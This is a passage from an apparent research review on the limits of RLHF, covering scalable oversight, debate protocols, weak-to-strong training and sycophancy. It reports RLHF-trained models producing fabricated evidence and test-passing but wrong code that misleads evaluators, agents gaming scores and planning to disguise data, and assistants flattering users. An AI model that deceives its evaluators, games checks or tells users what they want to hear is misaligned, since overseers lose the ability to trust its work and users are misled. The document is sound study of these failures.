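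Other evaluators saw eight criticisms of each summary, generated by the same language model. They found 45% of the planted flaws, still less than half, and spent about as long on each criticism as unassisted evaluators did. They also found fault with 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% without help. The help did not simply make evaluators accept bad criticisms, since the writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted evaluators' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted evaluators' criticisms.

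Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were also harder to criticise. But models could often recognise a flawed summary without explaining what was wrong with it, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap closes as models grow. They had trained their models to imitate human-written criticisms and did not know whether the benefits of scale would persist under reinforcement learning. This matters for RLHF, which rewards a policy for any flaw the evaluator misses.

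### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of that reward by training two models with about 7 billion parameters each. One read passages of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

For the questions, they tried a reward model based on general chatbot preferences and another based on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This rule roughly matched how their evaluators checked code.

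They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. These evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question or ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
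|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of outputs that were actually correct hardly rose in any of the three cases. After training, the first model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The second wrote tangled code that passed the few tests evaluators thought of. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the program from before training.

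Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of individual evaluators made more errors after training, depending on the task and reward, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more correct and misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause. Their method for detecting errors from a model's internal activity worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

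The time limits make the result less general than the paper's title suggests. People without time limits wrote the reference answers to the reading questions, so the questions were not beyond human ability, and a developer could have bought better judgements by paying for more time. The programming experiment also used no human feedback during training, so it was not strictly RLHF. But the question experiments did use reward models trained on human judgements. Nobody told the models to deceive, yet ordinary training produced more of the errors that evaluators miss. Training would create the same pressure towards such errors on tasks that no expert could check even with unlimited time, and a developer could not remove that pressure by paying for more time.

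### Weak supervisors and strong students

One possible remedy is to accept that people's labels contain mistakes and train a model to do what the labels were meant to convey. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of a human supervisor. The small model learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples, making mistakes. A much stronger model, the student, trained on those flawed labels. For comparison, the researchers also trained the strong model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

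$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap, a value of 0.5. A value of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the flawed labels.

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model has already learned much of what it needs from pretraining, so the labels only have to bring that knowledge out. The size of the benefit varied a great deal:

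- On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap.
- On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when the two models were closer in size.
- On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

The last result matters most here because it concerns a step of RLHF itself. Burns and colleagues improved some of the other results. They added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for trusting its own confident answers, which raised the typical recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student. They also trained a series of progressively larger models, each on the previous one's labels, which helped with chess but not with reward models.

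Collecting more flawed labels does not solve the problem, because a student that fits unlimited labels perfectly will reproduce every mistake and do no better than its supervisor. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. This resembles the rise and fall of the true reward when a policy optimises against a proxy. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and warns against training the student for too long.

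AI agents have since done much better on one version of the task. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving the most promising existing methods for two small open models and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents then recovered 97% in five more days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain disappeared in production.

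The agents could also submit their ideas to a server that scored them using the correct answers, which a real supervisor would not have for work that people cannot check. Anthropic adds that the agents gamed the score in ways the researchers had not anticipated, and concludes that the bottleneck has moved to designing good evaluations. The 97% figure therefore shows how well AI agents can search for a training method when they have a reliable measure of success, but not how to supervise a model without one.

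Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiments may be easier than supervising a superhuman model. First, a future model will probably have learned much about human behaviour, so it may imitate human mistakes more readily than today's strong models imitate the mistakes of small ones. Second, the strong models had seen human-level work on similar tasks during pretraining, while future models' training data may contain no superhuman work. If both differences make the experiments easier, a method that fails in them is unlikely to work on stronger models unless something else changes, but a method that succeeds may still fail later. The poor results for reward models are therefore better evidence about future models than the good results on language benchmarks.

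### Debate and its argument from complexity theory

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving human judges more help by having two AI agents debate. The agents take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose an answer depends on a calculation of about a million steps, which no judge has time to read. One debater claims that every step is correct. If the claim is false, the opponent picks a half of the calculation that contains an error. The first debater then has to defend that half, and the opponent divides it again. After 20 rounds only one step remains, and the judge can check it.

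Irving and colleagues proved more generally that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so in the example the honest opponent always knows which half contains the error.

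### Arguments with errors that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports experiments in which people debated questions, many about physics, before human judges. At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or ambiguous. Rule changes dealt with those tactics, but a dishonest debater could still often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

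Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some value $X$ and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but to know which, the honest debater would have to locate the factors, and no known method does that quickly. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the range until there are a million intervals and only one contains a factor, a random challenge has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the error.

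Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause real trouble, since judges could learn to distrust such arguments. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. To build one, a debater picks a claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater uses the claim to support the answer, then repeats the process. The debater doesn't need to know which claims are false.

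An honest argument can look the same to a judge as a dishonest one, because it too may be long and depend on every step, and the honest debater may be unable to prove that no step contains an error. In both cases, one debater says an error is very unlikely and the other says there is probably one somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own limited computing power. But if the debaters can do that, they might as well write out the whole argument and have a model check it. This seemed to block debate and similar methods that break a hard question into easier ones.

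### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removed part of this barrier by no longer requiring the honest side to find the error. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether that probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover earns a reward if the estimator's probabilities turn out to be inconsistent between rounds, or wrong at the end, in the direction the prover predicted.

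Suppose a conclusion requires all of 1,000 subclaims to be true, and exactly one is false, but neither AI knows which. The estimator can say, without contradiction, that the conclusion is false and that each subclaim is 99.9% likely to be true. Whichever subclaim the prover challenges, the estimate is almost certainly wrong by only 0.1 percentage points, so the prover gains almost nothing and the estimator defeats the argument without finding its flaw.

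Unfortunately, a dishonest estimator can give the same reply to an honest prover. If all 1,000 subclaims are true, each estimate of 99.9% is still wrong by only 0.1 points, although the estimator's verdict on the conclusion is completely wrong. The honest prover therefore needs an argument that small errors in its parts cannot overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$,

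$$P(\text{conclusion wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

For the argument with 1,000 necessary steps, $\rho$ is 1,000, so errors of 0.1% can add up to certain failure. Suppose instead that two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and the claim is that most did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so $\rho$ is only 4, whether there are 30 studies or 3,000.

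Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can earn a guaranteed reward if it has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim. They also prove that, for every dishonest prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward low without using vastly more computing power. Only the first guarantee requires stability, so when an argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true claim but does not reward the prover for defending a false one.

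In a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the work, Barnes praised the proof but said that the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. The original problem was to distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and the protocol rejects both when they are unstable. The 2020 result had suggested that a dishonest debater with an obfuscated argument could force an honest opponent to solve an intractable problem. The new rules prevent this, but many correct arguments may still be unusable.

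How many important questions have stable arguments is an open problem. Claims that rest on many independent observations are good candidates. Mathematical proofs are usually not stable, because one false step can ruin them, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving the mathematical parts of an argument to a proof checker. Even a stable argument can require many debates and a lot of computation. With $\rho = 4$ and six rounds of division, developers may need on the order of 4,000 debates to get one useful training signal. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. An estimator may need far less computation in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

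The theorem also does not show how to train the estimator. The proof constructs a good estimator by repeatedly comparing its estimates with the right answers, which developers would not have. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play prover–estimator games and found that the agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no information. Ordinary training can therefore fail to find a good strategy even when one exists, just as gradient descent can fail to learn parity.

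Two further assumptions concern the participants. Irving explained in the online discussion that the estimator must know roughly what the prover knows, since a stronger prover could hide flaws from it. The human judge must also answer the final question correctly. If people make the same systematic mistake about many simple questions, that mistake can carry through the debate into the answer to a hard one. The first version of the main theorem also contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it.

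### Tests with judges and wider gaps in ability

Experiments give debate some support. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes two studies from 2024, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues and by Arnesen and colleagues, in which optimising the debaters made judges more accurate. Optimisation did not have this benefit in consultancy, where a single AI argues for an answer without an opponent. The models that Wen and colleagues trained also had no opponent. An opponent may therefore be what makes persuasive skill informative for the judge.

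Most experiments on debate use language models as both judges and debaters. Barnes would prefer studies that use well-trained human judges and test whether they almost always reach the right answer, instead of whether debate beats some weaker method. Irving thinks the experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. If so, their good results are little evidence of whether such arguments would appear in practice.

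Another approach is to measure how oversight gets worse as the gap in ability grows. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treats oversight as a game and rates the players with Elo scores, as in chess, where a 400-point advantage means an expected score of about ten to one. The study then estimates how well oversight would work in a chain in which each trusted model supervises a stronger one, which then becomes a supervisor itself. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates were:

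| Game | Successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for stronger systems. They come from a model fitted to particular games, so they don't predict the failure rate of a real training process. But at the same gap in general ability, the chance of success varied more than fivefold between games, so how far a supervisor can fall behind depends heavily on the task and the method of oversight.

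### Judging research without an answer key

All these experiments need a known answer or a clear winner, but developers also want AI systems to do work that has neither. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement reached 68% for judgements they made with strong confidence.

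The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores matched these preferences 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and none of the other models did clearly better than guessing. Some models' preferences changed when the proposals appeared in a different order. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the original prompt, despite instructions not to.

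The 77% figure measures agreement with the human researchers because, as Anthropic explains, nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. If the researchers shared a mistaken preference, a model would score better by copying it. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models used little computation, which may not be enough for a considered opinion.

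Both the researchers and the models might do better with more time. But the initial disagreement suggests that evaluation can be poor even before AI systems surpass people. Experts already struggle to agree on what good work is on questions like these, and current models cannot reliably reproduce even the experts' most confident judgements. An AI assistant is therefore likely to be least reliable on the work where evaluators most need help.

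### Whether assisted feedback is still RLHF

Casper and colleagues define the feedback step of RLHF as eliciting evaluations of model outputs from humans. Someone who reads an AI-written criticism before scoring a summary is still evaluating the summary, so the method Saunders and colleagues tested fits the definition. Weak-to-strong training also fits if people supply the labels for a reward model that then learns to judge better than they do, but replacing people with an AI judge does not fit.

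In prover–estimator debate, a person judges only the last subclaim, and the earlier rewards depend on whether the estimator's numbers are consistent with each other. One could call this either an elaborate way of eliciting human feedback or a new method that uses a little of it.

The claim that people cannot evaluate hard tasks is most convincing for people working alone. If RLHF allows AI assistance, the claim has to be that no assistance will ever be good enough. None of these experiments shows that, and the debate theorem counts against it for questions with stable arguments. But counting assisted evaluation as RLHF does not make the problem tractable. Evaluators with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws, and nobody has shown that debate works reliably on tasks that experts cannot check.

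Judging whether models' ability to mislead evaluators is a fundamental limitation requires comparing how fast training improves the policy's ability to hide errors with how fast it improves an AI assistant's ability to find them. Wen and colleagues measured only the first, using evaluators who had no AI help. They point out that most research on assistance has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Repeating their experiment with an assistant that trains alongside the policy would test this directly. If evaluators with that help still approved more wrong answers as training went on, the case for a fundamental limitation would be much stronger.

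## Failures observed in deployed models: sycophancy

If companies know about a failure, want to fix it and still release models that have it, their training method may be unable to prevent it. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate, is a well-documented example. Researchers had measured it in five assistants by 2023, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because of it. But a failure can also persist because nobody tested for it, because fixing it costs too much, or because customers like it.

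### How often assistants gave way in 2023

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested two Claude models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now long out of date. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, most for Llama 2 and least for GPT-4. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to have written it. They often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, even though they could name the right poet when asked directly.

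To test whether human feedback rewarded this behaviour, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data using 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A simple formula based on these features predicted 71.3% of people's choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model did. Agreement with the user was one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. People also tended to choose truthful responses.

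Later work suggests that the preference for agreement is inconsistent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the margin was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

Sharma and colleagues also used 266 common misconceptions to compare truthful responses with persuasive sycophantic ones. Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic response above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. Independent crowd workers, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

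### How training amplifies a slight preference

Training can greatly amplify raters' small preference for agreement. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model endorses it 20% of the time. Raters choose the endorsement over a correction in 55% of comparisons, so the endorsement's Bradley–Terry score is 0.2 higher. Training with a KL penalty weight of $\beta = 1$ raises the endorsement rate to 23%, and training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to 65%. If raters instead chose the correction 55% of the time, training with $\beta = 0.1$ would cut the rate to 3%.

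Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when the rate must rise. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ endorses the false belief and 0 if it does not. For the best policy under a KL penalty, the change in the probability of endorsement is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A(y),\, e^{r(y)/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]},$$

where both the covariance and the average are over the starting model's responses. Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among endorsements than among other responses. With light training, this amounts to comparing average rewards. A starting model that almost never endorses the belief leaves training little to amplify.

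Stronger training can reverse the direction of the change, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 0, 99% of endorsements score −1, and the remaining 1% are charming enough to score 5. Endorsements then score lower than corrections on average. Light training with $\beta = 5$ reduces their share from 20% to 17%, but stronger training with $\beta = 1$ raises it to 32%. A developer who checked for sycophancy only after light training would wrongly expect further training to reduce it.

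How strongly raters prefer one response to another also matters. Suppose raters prefer an endorsement to a correction 60% of the time on nine prompts out of ten, but only 1% of the time on the tenth, where the endorsement is plainly dangerous. Endorsements win 54% of comparisons overall, yet the reward model scores them lower on average than corrections, because the Bradley–Terry model represents a 99% loss rate as a very large gap in scores.

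Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models favour agreement. For each question with a false belief added, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. Endorsements had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

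RLHF therefore does not always amplify sycophancy, which may explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results. Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses reduced two forms of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning during Claude 2's training increased two forms. Developers who look only at an average across all questions can miss a large group on which training makes the model worse.

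### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. If $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among endorsements and $m_0$ is the average among other responses, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the first example, the penalty is 0.2, exactly the advantage that raters gave to endorsement. The paper proves that among all policies that don't increase sycophancy, the corrected policy stays closest to what ordinary RLHF would produce. The paper does not test this minimal penalty, but it cites earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a cruder penalty for agreement reduced sycophancy.

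The penalty only stops training from making the model more sycophantic, so the model in the example would still endorse the false belief 20% of the time. A larger penalty could lower that rate. Either way, developers need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a response endorses a belief only by omission. They also need to know that the user is wrong, because penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right. Knowing this is feasible for established facts but much harder when evaluators cannot judge the answer themselves, which is also when models learn to mislead them.

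A developer who uses the penalty is still doing RLHF, because the penalty only changes the reward. Amplification is therefore tractable where developers can identify false beliefs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company got the balance of rewards wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first statement.

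OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday 27 April it had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases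 and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when test and trial results are good.

With the thumbs-up signal, the person rating the answer also wrote the prompt, which Shapira and colleagues expect to make sycophancy worse. Someone who holds a false belief may reward an answer for agreeing with it, while an independent rater might not hold that belief. They present this as a conjecture, and the GPT-4o case can't confirm it because OpenAI changed several things at once.

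Both the withdrawn version and the one that replaced it were trained by reinforcement learning on a mixture of rewards. The withdrawn version's extra sycophancy was therefore a tractable problem, and OpenAI removed it within days. But the restored version may still have been somewhat sycophantic, so the case provides little evidence about how far the same method could reduce sycophancy.

### Whether sycophancy has fallen

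When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. In a harder test later that year, Ivo Petrov and colleagues altered competition mathematics problems to make the statements false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5 did best of the models they tested, but it still went along with the false statement 29% of the time.

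These figures measure different behaviour, so neither continues the series from 2023. A fall in sycophancy on a fixed set of questions may also occur because a newer model resists pressure better or because it knows more of the answers. To separate these causes, researchers could choose questions that each model answers correctly about equally often when the user expresses no opinion, then measure how much accuracy drops when the user suggests a wrong answer.

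### Other reasons for persistence

The GPT-4o case supports two explanations for sycophancy that do not involve the limits of RLHF. One is poor measurement, since OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but did not test for it before release. The other is a commercial incentive to keep models agreeable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites work by Myra Cheng and colleagues showing that people can prefer and trust sycophantic personal advice. A company that makes its model less agreeable may therefore see its user ratings fall, even if the advice improves. Sycophancy could then persist even though the company knows how to reduce it.

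Cost is a less convincing explanation for some of the sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues made Claude 2's reward model less favourable to sycophancy by adding to its input a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers. This cost almost nothing and required no new feedback. But the modified reward model still did not match a perfect judge, and hiring experts to correct the remaining errors would cost much more than using crowd workers.

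Pretraining is another likely cause. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that the behaviour came from its pretraining text or its early training on example responses. They also instructed a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 responses for each misconception, and selected the best one using either Claude 2's reward model or a judge that always favoured the truth. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected response was still sycophantic about 75% of the time with the reward model and about 25% with the judge. In this artificial test, a better judge would have removed most of the failures. The rest presumably remained because the model had not produced a truthful response.

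If pretraining is the main cause, replacing RLHF would not remove sycophancy. If user ratings are the main cause, sycophancy should rise during RLHF and fall when independent experts replace users as raters. Developers could test this by training copies of one model on the same prompts with different raters.

### AI agents that reduce measurable failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how much an intensive search for training methods could reduce sycophancy and nine other failures. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with between 2 and 7 billion parameters. They read earlier research, proposed methods and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger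 model or use test data, and a separate program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The score was the share of the gap between the original model and perfect performance that a method closed, combined across three to five tests. The combination was a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one test scored zero. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives these results:

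| Failure | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Power-seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

Of the ten failures, sycophancy improved least, although the agents tried 221 methods against it. This may be due to the tests or the 2-billion-parameter model they used, so it does not show that sycophancy is the hardest of the ten to fix in larger models. The best methods for all ten failures also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on larger models.

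Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best of their four ideas for sycophancy closed 12% of the gap, and the agents passed it after 7.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score is also somewhat inflated because it was the best of many noisy measurements.

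In 98% of their attempts to reduce sycophancy, the agents trained the model on non-sycophantic answers that the model had written itself. This is supervised training on examples, which needs no reward model or human comparisons. It can supplement RLHF, since developers already train on examples before reinforcement learning, but its success doesn't show that better preference learning would have worked. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and a later round of RLHF that rewarded agreement could bring the sycophancy back.

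Methods that did well on the tests did not always do well in conversation. When the researchers made the agents look for more original methods, the winning method for sycophancy scored at least as well on the tests but worse in an automated audit that used longer exchanges. Methods developed against a single test did not generalise. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. In one case, an agent planned to disguise training data that imitated the sycophancy test.

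All of this depended on having tests to improve against. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automating alignment research more broadly could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. Without such tests, people have to judge the research themselves and may miss its errors. Chen and colleagues accept this distinction and limit their conclusion to well-characterised failures. Some failures have no test because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one.

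### When a failure does not appear

If a failure's persistence is weak evidence that a method cannot be fixed, its absence can be equally weak evidence that the method works. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models. It claims that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills they would need to do harm undetected, but a badly aligned model could lack those skills too.

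METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say the company removed nothing and their conclusions did not change.

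A low risk can come from limited capabilities instead of successful training, so a year without a serious incident is weaker evidence of alignment when a model is less capable. Suppose someone initially considers a model equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and assumes that an aligned model would never cause a serious incident. If a misaligned model were capable enough to have a 50% chance of causing one in a given year, a year without one would raise the probability of alignment from 50% to 67%. If limited capabilities reduced that chance to 1%, a year without one would raise the probability of alignment only to 50.3%.

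Sycophancy shows up early because a model needs no special skill to agree with someone. Hiding sabotage from a careful reviewer takes much more ability, so a training method could fail to prevent such sabotage for years before anyone saw an example. One limitation Anthropic lists for its own assessment is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If they do, a good safety record with weaker models would be little evidence that the next one is safe, and developers would need evidence from tests that a misaligned model could fail.
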